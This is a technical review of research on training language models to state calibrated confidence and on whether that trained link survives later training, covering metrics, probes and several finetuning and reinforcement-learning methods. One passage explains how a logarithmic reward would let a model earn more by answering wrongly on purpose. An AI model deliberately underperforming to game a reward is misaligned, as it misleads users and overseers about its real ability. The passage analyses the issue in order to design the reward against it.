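# Whether a language model's trained self-reports of confidence survive later training

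## What would it mean for a confidence report to survive further training?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its stated confidence is the probability or phrase it writes beside an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right, such as "80% sure" or "probably". Many papers call this verbal or verbalized confidence. It needs only one generation and works through any text interface. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that most commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and that repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, trace research on the subject to 2022 and find that most studies prompt a model for a number. Phrases are harder to score because people use and read the word "possible"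 for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Models without special training tend to overstate their confidence. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model the benchmark's developers tested, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Finetuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, can make stated confidence depend on an internal signal, which is information that predicts whether the answer is right. The signal may lie in the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text), in its token probabilities or in the agreement among repeated samples. The trained link is the dependence of stated confidence on such a signal, when finetuning has created or strengthened that dependence.

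Developers often continue training a model after teaching it to report its confidence, for reasons unrelated to confidence. The report survives if the stated number still follows the model's internal signal afterwards. This is different from the number still looking accurate, and the usual metrics can fail to distinguish the two.

### The order of training

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts with good responses. Preference training moves it toward responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. One form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human preferences scores whole responses. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains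 on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check of the final answer, which suits mathematics and code. Developers may then adapt the model to tools or to a field such as medicine.

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families with openly documented training, both go from SFT to DPO to RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Other models are trained in a different order. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an Amazon recipe with eight stages in series. It starts with SFT, continues through reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and ends with RLHF. Training for the small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) alternates reinforcement learning with short SFT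 stages and averages the weights of several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along the way.

A developer who has taught a model to state its confidence may want to improve its reasoning or tool use, each of which takes another stage of training. Other organizations may download the finished model and finetune it on their own documents without caring how it reports confidence.

Chang and colleagues say that the order of their training stages does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. Their results show modest losses. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 in the final model. Other scores kept rising, including one for multi-turn instruction following, which went from 55.8 after its own stage to 65.8 at the end. None of the eight stages targets stated confidence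 and the benchmarks don't measure it, so a trained link could weaken in such a pipeline without anyone noticing.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

For each answer i, the standard metrics require a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 and a correctness label yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns 0.45, 45 in 100 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k:

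ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

ECE hides the direction of the error. The overconfidence gap supplies it:

overconfidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy

The Brier score works answer by answer and takes the mean squared error, so that a confident mistake costs a great deal:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets won, with half credit for a tie. Writing c₊ for the confidence on a right answer and c₋ for the confidence on a wrong one:

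AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ · P(c₊ = c₋)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to every one doesn't change it, a limitation that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

The half credit creates a difficulty with saturation, the state in which a model gives nearly the same high confidence to every answer. A saturated model that always writes 1.0 gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a model whose confidences vary at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore use strict pairwise ranking (SPR), in which ties earn nothing:

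SPR = P(c₊ > c₋)

The saturated model now scores 0.

Discrimination matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews. With that signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers means discarding 52% of the correct ones too. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still means discarding about 28% of them.

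Faithfulness is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its own internal signal. A model that writes "90%" for a wrong answer is still faithful if its internal signal is also high. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. Faithfulness comes closest to what a trained link provides, and neither ECE nor AUROC measures it.

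### A worked example

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.6 for every answer. Model B gives 0.9 for each right answer and 0.8 for each wrong one.

Model A has one bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's confidence is 0.1 too low on six answers and 0.8 too high on four. With a bin for each confidence value, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. But it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.

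| Case | ECE | Brier | AUROC | SPR | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, six of ten right | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, six of ten right | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 | 1 | +0.26 |
| Model A, eight of ten right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 |

The two Brier scores for six right answers are close, but for opposite reasons. Under the Murphy decomposition, the score equals reliability error (the squared distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin) minus resolution (how far accuracy in the bins departs from overall accuracy) plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Model A and 0.262 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.262 for Model B. Model B's reliability error is large, but its resolution is as high as it can be. A user could repair Model B by reading 0.9 as "right" and 0.8 as "wrong", but relabelling can't help with Model A because its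 confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Real systems behave like Model A more often than a low ECE suggests. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement across samples and an internal signal, and found statistically indistinguishable ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, though the pooled ECEs cover somewhat different questions for each signal. But agreement across samples had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a model that learned confidence from correctness labels alone matched the paper's preferred method on ECE in most cases but had a worse AUROC when labels were scarce. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to state something close to its average accuracy.

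If later training raises Model A's accuracy to 0.8 while it still writes 0.6, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, even though its reported confidence hasn't changed. Its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas. With constant confidence q and accuracy a, ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Higher accuracy can also lower the ECE of an overconfident model. If a model always writes 0.9, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 when its accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Most later training aims to raise accuracy, so comparing ECE before and after mixes a change in ability with a change in reporting.

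### Three failures that look alike

If a model's confidence reports score poorly after later training, the model's abilities may have changed while its reports did not, its internal confidence signal may have weakened, or the reports may no longer follow that signal as they were trained to. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to measure the signal without relying on what the model says.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict something, here whether the answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues use one simple form, which averages the hidden states over all tokens and takes a weighted sum of the result. Training the probe does not change the model. If a probe predicts correctness well, the hidden states contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information when it states its confidence.

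Model A's rise to eight in ten is a case of outdated numbers. In a model with a real link, stated confidence and the probe would both rank answers as well as before and still move together, while ECE and the overconfidence gap would shift. The fix is a new conversion from stated number to observed accuracy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied a related problem with token probabilities in *Continual Calibration*. They used a cut-off on those probabilities to build sets of candidate answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time, then finetuned the models on one task after another while keeping the old cut-off. In one model, Pythia-1.4B, the success rate of the sets on a language-inference task dropped from 87% to 34% after finetuning on an unrelated task, while accuracy moved by two points. In Llama-3 8B, refitting the cut-off with 200 held-out examples per task reduced the drop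 in success rate on a mixed sequence of tasks from 33.1 points to 1.8. Ability hardly changed here, so the scale of the scores had gone out of date. The recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a refitted cut-off can restore the success rate by admitting more candidates, even when the scores rank answers badly.

Model B illustrates the other two failures. Suppose that after later training it still gets six answers right, but writes 0.9 on three right and two wrong answers and 0.8 on the other three right and two wrong. Its AUROC is now 0.5. If the best probe also manages only 0.5, the signal has weakened, and the stated number may still reflect it as closely as before. If the probe still separates right from wrong answers perfectly, the information is still there but the link has broken, so the stated number no longer reflects it. The ten confidences and correctness labels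 are identical in both cases, so no metric computed from those alone can distinguish them.

Scores can even improve when the link breaks. If later training reduces Model B to writing 0.6 on everything, its ECE falls from 0.38 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.262 to 0.24, but its reports no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. This makes studies that report only one number hard to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) prompted models for a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after finetuning and found that standard SFT worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points in one setting. Any of the three failures, or a drop in accuracy, could have caused that deterioration.

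### What a test of survival requires

To test whether the link survives later training, researchers need to record stated confidence, correctness and a probe's prediction on the same set of questions three times. They do this before and after training the link, to check whether that training created it. They then record all three again after further training that contains no confidence statements and no reward for them.

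The questions have to be the same because averages hide changes in opposite directions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tests the same items before and after each stage and separately counts those that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Yang and colleagues compare two models' confidence only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, which holds accuracy constant and kept a median of 78% of the questions in their experiments. The same method works for one model at two points in its training.

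Researchers also need comparison models, because a model at the end of a training sequence carries the effects of every earlier stage, and a single sequence cannot show which stage caused which effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training paths that include, omit or reorder stages. For confidence, the most useful comparison is a model that gets the later training without the link stage. If its stated confidence looks the same as that of the model with the link stage, little of the link is left. Researchers may keep the old probe frozen or refit it to the new hidden states. The probe's training questions should not appear in the later training data. Sarfati and colleagues had such an overlap and warn that similar probe performance across their models is therefore no evidence that training leaves the hidden states unchanged.

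Even with all this in place, stated confidence and the probe may agree only because both track how hard a question is. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, address this with a "knowledge contrast set" of questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. A question's difficulty is the same for both checkpoints, so confidence that reflects only difficulty cannot distinguish the checkpoint that is right from the one that is wrong. They then reused an early checkpoint's confidences for later checkpoints. These copied confidences still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on the full set of trivia questions, but fell to chance level (0.5) on the contrast set. Confidence reports can therefore score well after later training even if they no longer respond to changes in the model.

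The same study comes close to testing survival. Wang and colleagues trained small add-on weights, called adapters, to produce confidence estimates from early pretraining checkpoints, then attached them to later checkpoints of the same model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, these adapters reached an AUROC of 0.860 on the full set of trivia questions, compared with 0.898 for adapters trained on the later checkpoints. On the contrast set, the figures were 0.688 and 0.827. This is not a full test of survival because the adapter stays fixed while the rest of the model changes, whereas ordinary later training can also overwrite the readout (the computation that turns what a model represents into what it writes).

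They also showed that a good score before later training is little guarantee of a good score afterward. When they gave adapters random labels for a later checkpoint, the adapters worked as well as before on the earlier checkpoint but generally failed on the later one. Many ways of computing a confidence fit a given model equally well, but only some still work after later training.

Other experiments have the right sequence of stages but train confidence in every stage. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on tool use and then on chemistry questions. They report that their method prevents "calibration forgetting", but the method supplies a confidence target in both stages. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidence finetuning stage followed by reinforcement learning that also rewards calibrated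 confidence. In both cases, good calibration at the end could come from the last stage rather than the first.

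## How does finetuning tie a stated number to an internal signal?

No dataset lists the true probability that a particular model will answer a particular question correctly, so developers train confidence reports on substitutes. These include a probe's output, the agreement among repeated answers, the correctness of individual answers and the probability of the answer's tokens. The finetuned model learns to predict the substitute, including its errors, so the choice of substitute largely determines what the stated confidence depends on.

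### The first trained reports

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, which they split into sub-tasks by number of digits and format. For each sub-task they sampled 100 questions, recorded GPT-3's answers and calculated the share that were right. They then used that share as the confidence label for every answer in the sub-task, so if GPT-3 got 21% right, all 100 examples carried the label "21%".

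Such labels ignore differences within a sub-task. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which might get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model could also learn the labels by recognising the type of problem, without using any information about its own answer. To check for this, the researchers trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%, and tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%.

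On these new questions, the finetuned model had a Brier score of 0.220. The probability of GPT-3's answer tokens scored 0.374, and the constant guess that worked best on the training problems scored 0.341. The finetuned model was still underconfident, because its stated confidence reflected the harder training problems. On multiplication and division, it did about as well as the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probability did better at 0.104.

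These different patterns fit Lin and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3 had not simply learned to write out its token probabilities. They also found that 50 examples in the prompt, without finetuning, gave almost the same calibration as finetuning on about 10,000. Much of the useful information was probably already in the model, and finetuning taught the model to report it.

### Targets from a probe

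A probe can supply a separate confidence target for each answer, drawn from the model's own hidden states. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, calls this probe-targeted finetuning. The model first answers questions with known solutions, and the researcher records its hidden state h for each answer. A linear probe then learns weights w and an offset b so that p predicts whether the answer is right:

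p = σ(wᵀh + b)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Each p becomes the confidence target for its answer, so a score of 0.66 turns into "66%".

The last step finetunes a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Cacioli put adapters on parts of the attention mechanism, which moves information between token positions, and on the layers that process each position separately. Cacioli left the attention queries, attention values and final output layer unchanged.

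The experiments covered eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before finetuning, their mean stated confidence was about 95% to 99%, but probes on their hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in every model except Qwen 72B. In the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, finetuning recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. A figure above 100% means the stated confidence ranked answers better than the probe that supplied the targets. This is possible because a linear probe takes only a weighted sum of a hidden state, while the finetuned model can combine information from many layers and positions.

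The result at 70 billion parameters was weaker. Two stages of finetuning closed 66% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.797, but only when Cacioli read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible confidence tokens. A user who sees only the written number can't see these probabilities. Calibration also needed a separate step, Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. The ECE was 0.042 after this step.

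Cacioli then used activation patching to test where the effect arises. This method copies hidden states from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Patching at the confidence token affected the confidence, while patching in the middle of the question gave only chance-level results. The effect worked in both directions (91% forward, 89% reverse) and followed layer depth almost perfectly. Patching left 83% of answers unchanged. Cacioli interprets the original saturation as a routing problem, in which the model has information about correctness but little of it reaches the place where it writes the number. The tests support that reading, though they don't identify the components involved. The 17% of answers that changed suggest that confidence and answering are not fully separate.

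*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) tests a similar hypothesis in Llama-3.1-8B. One of its predictions is that training makes self-evaluation easier to recover from the hidden states behind the confidence report. If finetuning mainly connects information already in the model to the number it states, later training could damage that connection and leave the information intact.

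Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, pose an extra difficulty because they may also state a confidence in the chain of thought. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted probe-guided training to these models. They sampled 20 responses to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and applied a probe to the hidden state just before the final answer. They then replaced every confidence stated in a response with the probe's score for that response. A second model filtered out responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a 35. They finetuned a model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

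They also used the same procedure to train models on two other targets, accuracy across the 20 samples and the share of samples that gave the same answer. The results below are for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three sets of factual questions not in the training data.

| Confidence target | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Accuracy across samples | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
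| Agreement across samples | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Probe score for each response | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Mean probe score for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Finetuning on the responses with their original confidence left ECE at 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new confidence numbers. The finetuned models also stayed close to their own targets. On the quarter of TriviaQA responses where the original confidence most exceeded the probe's score, the model finetuned on probe targets differed from the probe by at most 0.16 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model finetuned on the original confidences.

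Accuracy across samples was a closer estimate than the probe's score of how often the model gets each training question right, but Xi and colleagues argue that training on it produces a worse model because some of its variation can't be learned. The probe computes its score from the hidden state, so a finetuned model can find the same pattern in new questions. Accuracy across samples also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question.

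To test the explanation, they separated each target's ranking of the training examples from its numerical values. Combining the probe's ranking with the values from sample accuracy gave an ECE of 0.145 on the new question sets. Combining the sample-accuracy ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than sample accuracy alone. Using the probe's ranking instead of sample-accuracy targets also improved the Brier score, and 92% of that improvement came from questions that the model got right less than 5% of the time.

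Calling the result a self-report is complicated because the finetuning targets came from a closely related model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues probed the reasoning model but finetuned the base checkpoint from the same family, which gave slightly higher accuracy. Finetuning the reasoning model itself still lowered ECE to 0.135, so the method doesn't depend on switching models.

The probe was also much better at identifying questions the model can answer than at finding the right answer among several attempts at one question. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. This explains why giving every response to a question the same target worked slightly better than scoring each response separately. A finding in *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) seems to conflict with this. They identify models' failure to take their own answers into account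 as a primary cause of overconfidence, and they finetune models to correct it. The two findings are compatible if the confidence scores serve different purposes. Good average calibration may need little more than an estimate of how often the model gets a question right, but a user choosing between two answers to that question needs confidence that depends on the answer.

Finetuning a model to state a probe's scores also teaches it the probe's errors. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's mean score was still 0.67, and the finetuned model also failed to detect the errors.

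### Targets from repeated answers

Researchers can build confidence targets without access to a model's hidden states by asking it the same question several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, after preregistering the procedure and success criteria. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

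Counting correct answers requires an answer key, so this target mixes agreement with correctness. Ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5% even though they agree perfectly.

The registered experiment failed. Cacioli had kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could fit most of the data by always writing 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

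Putting the excluded questions back raised AUROC to 0.774 on held-out questions. A control model trained with the same targets assigned to questions at random got 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement. Cacioli made this change after seeing the first result, and the improvement needs replication. Accuracy still fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the finetuning changed the answers as well as the confidence.

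The rescued model wrote either 5% or 95% for almost every question. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95%, so both numbers were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. The training data probably explain this, because Gemma had answered 84.6% of the questions either always or never correctly. Cacioli compares the AUROC for ten samples (0.999) with the AUROC for one stated number (0.774) and estimates that about 22.5% of the discrimination is lost. But measured from the chance level of 0.5, the loss is about 45%.

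Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used agreement more directly. They took the share of samples that matched the most common answer and converted it to a confidence target, using the accuracy observed at each level of agreement. For example, if answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time, the target is 0.7. They also added noise so that the model would not memorise a few fixed values. The conversion corrects for agreement that exceeds accuracy on average, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently still gets the same target as a correct answer with equal agreement.

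Agreement can also be too low. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, the probe's mean score was far higher than the share of matching answers on 13.4% of questions. Agreement underestimated accuracy by 0.38 on those questions, and the model trained on agreement reproduced the error.

### Training on correctness

A developer can also skip the intermediate estimate and train on whether each answer was right. Each label is only 1 or 0, but a model can still learn to state probabilities between 0 and 1 if it is trained with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Such a rule gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the true one.

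Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted it to the way a language model writes numbers. When the model is about to state its confidence, it has a probability qᵢ of writing each number i from 0 to N, where N might be 100. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tokenized Brier score is

L = Σᵢ qᵢ · (z − i/N)²

This is the average squared error over all the numbers the model might write. Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being right. The expected loss is then

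E[L] = Σᵢ qᵢ · (p − i/N)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated number, so the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the i/N closest to p.

ConfTuner reached its best performance with 2,000 training examples and one sampled answer per example. Averaged over five sets of questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.277 to 0.108 and raised its AUROC from 0.592 to 0.674. Results varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on HotpotQA, the question set used for training, fell from 0.631 but was still 0.421. The theorem describes the best possible solution, and ordinary finetuning may stop well short of it.

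Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to rate answers from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own confidence. Llama can't read GPT-4o's hidden states, so it must have used the question, the answer and its own knowledge of the subject. Training on correctness rewards any useful predictor, including the difficulty of the question, so good calibration afterward is weaker evidence that a model's stated confidence is linked to its own uncertainty.

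Xi and colleagues compared ConfTuner with probe targets on Qwen3-14B. On new question sets, ConfTuner ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.783, and had a better Brier score. Probe targets gave a slightly lower ECE (0.113 against 0.125). But ConfTuner trains only the final number. When its responses also included a confidence in the chain of thought, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained with probe targets. The comparison uses only one ConfTuner run.

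Reinforcement learning can train answers and confidence together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence c, and then receives the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

The first term rewards a right answer and the second subtracts the Brier score. With probability p the answer is right and the reward is 1 − (c − 1)². Otherwise the reward is −c². The average is

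E[R] = p · [1 − (c − 1)²] − (1 − p) · c² = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, because any other value makes the squared term positive. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 at a stated confidence of 0.7, but only 0.40 at 1. When c equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

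Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, a right answer earns 1 + log c and a wrong one earns log(1 − c), where c is the model's stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence then earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues avoid this by requiring a bounded score.

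One experiment used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model reached 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. The same training with a reward for correctness alone produced 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. On six other question sets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21 and its AUROC 0.68, compared with 0.40 and 0.54 for the base model. On mathematics, a short supervised stage before RLCR gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, possibly because the model had forgotten earlier abilities.

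Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise well because the model's stated confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves. This adjustment depends on the reward, so later training that raises accuracy without it would not correct the stated confidence. The reward also acts only on confidences the model writes, and a saturated model, which writes nearly the same confidence every time, offers few alternatives to reinforce. The CalibSFT method of Wang and colleagues therefore first uses supervised finetuning to shape the starting distribution of confidences.

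In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train only the confidence report. The model first generates an answer, which stays fixed while training adjusts the tokens of the report. The reward for stating confidence c is log c if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, with limits to prevent infinite penalties. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c). This is highest where p/c = (1 − p)/(1 − c), which again gives c = p. The logarithmic score is safe here because training does not reward the choice of answer, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly.

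On TriviaQA, this finetuning reduced the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. A probe on the hidden states had a similar ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUROC of 0.817. The model's accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Because a change in the answers can't explain the improvement, the method is useful for studying the link between the stated number and the internal signal. Fixing the answers during training only removes the direct incentive to change them, though, and updating shared weights can still affect answers in other settings.

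### Targets from token probability

Token probabilities offer a simple internal signal, especially for multiple-choice questions. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) copied each of a model's responses and replaced the stated confidence with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer letter. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the edited response over the original, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

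The method worked best on Gemma-2-9B. The average distance between stated confidence and token probability fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points over four question sets, and their rank correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.42. But stated confidence and token probability were both mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from a collapse toward high values. The average distance grew from 23.0 to 48.9 points on Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 on Llama-3.2-3B. DPO may suit the task poorly because it only trains the model to prefer one number to another. If the target is 62 and the original number is 90, the pair doesn't indicate that 60 is a better answer than 20.

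Even if a model's stated confidence perfectly matched its token probabilities, it could still be miscalibrated, because those probabilities can be too high. Reasoning models are especially prone to this problem because they often settle on an answer in the chain of thought, then assign almost all probability to the tokens of the final answer. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's answer probability had an ECE of 0.695 and an AUROC of 0.586 on new question sets, both worse than for its original stated confidence. Training such a model to report its token probabilities could make its reports less useful to the reader, even if they matched that internal signal more closely.

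### Transfer to new questions and tasks

Finetuning can improve a model's confidence reports on subjects it wasn't finetuned on, which suggests that it learns more than to recognise its training questions. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on medicine, law and common misconceptions. On medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18, and on legal questions ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20. On questions about misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18, so the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones even though the stated numbers matched its accuracy less closely.

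Other training methods produce a similar pattern. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama model on trivia, and its ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, its AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but its ECE stayed near 0.282.

Transfer to a different way of expressing confidence was less reliable. Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to compare two questions and choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. After training on comparisons alone, AUROC for stated confidence on medical questions was 0.69, slightly below the original 0.71. Training on both tasks raised it to 0.79. If both tasks used the same internal estimate and finetuning improved that estimate, training on comparisons alone should also have improved stated confidence. Li and colleagues did find transfer with ConfTuner, where training on percentages also improved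 the ranking when models used "high", "medium" and "low". Those words still describe confidence in a single answer, so the change in task was much smaller.

Transfer tests change the questions or the format but not the model, so they don't test whether the link between the internal signal and the stated number survives later training. Good transfer makes it less likely that the model memorised its training questions, but it doesn't measure how much the weights can change before the link fails. A link that works for medicine, law and trivia might weaken after a short round of training without confidence reports, and a narrower link might last if later training doesn't change the relevant weights. The failure to transfer between the two confidence tasks suggests that finetuning may connect the internal signal to a particular form of report. If so, later training that changes how the model writes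 its answers could bypass the link even when the signal remains.

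## Where in the model does the trained link sit?

To write "80%" after an answer, a model has to estimate how likely the answer is to be right and carry that estimate to the position where it writes the number. Later training could disturb either step. The risk depends on where in the network each step happens and on whether the estimate can reach that position by more than one route.

### How a model computes a confidence number

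A model might work out its confidence only when a prompt asks for it, by going back over the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer as it finishes writing it and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these two possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using trivia questions. The paper focuses on two tokens: the line break straight after the answer, and the colon after which the model writes its confidence. The request for a rating comes after the line break, and the model processes each token without access to later ones, so any confidence information at the line break must predate the request.

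The first method was activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a hidden state and measures how the output changes. The direction was the average difference between hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, it peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

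They then used activation patching, first replacing the answer's tokens with averages. This left the model unable to judge the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone recovered part of the lost confidence, with the largest recovery at layer 25. Restoring it at the colon after layer 30 recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but this is less informative because the model computes its output directly from that state.

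Kumaran and colleagues also swapped the line break's hidden state between questions to test whether it held only the content of the answer. Inserting the state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence on a high-confidence one, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

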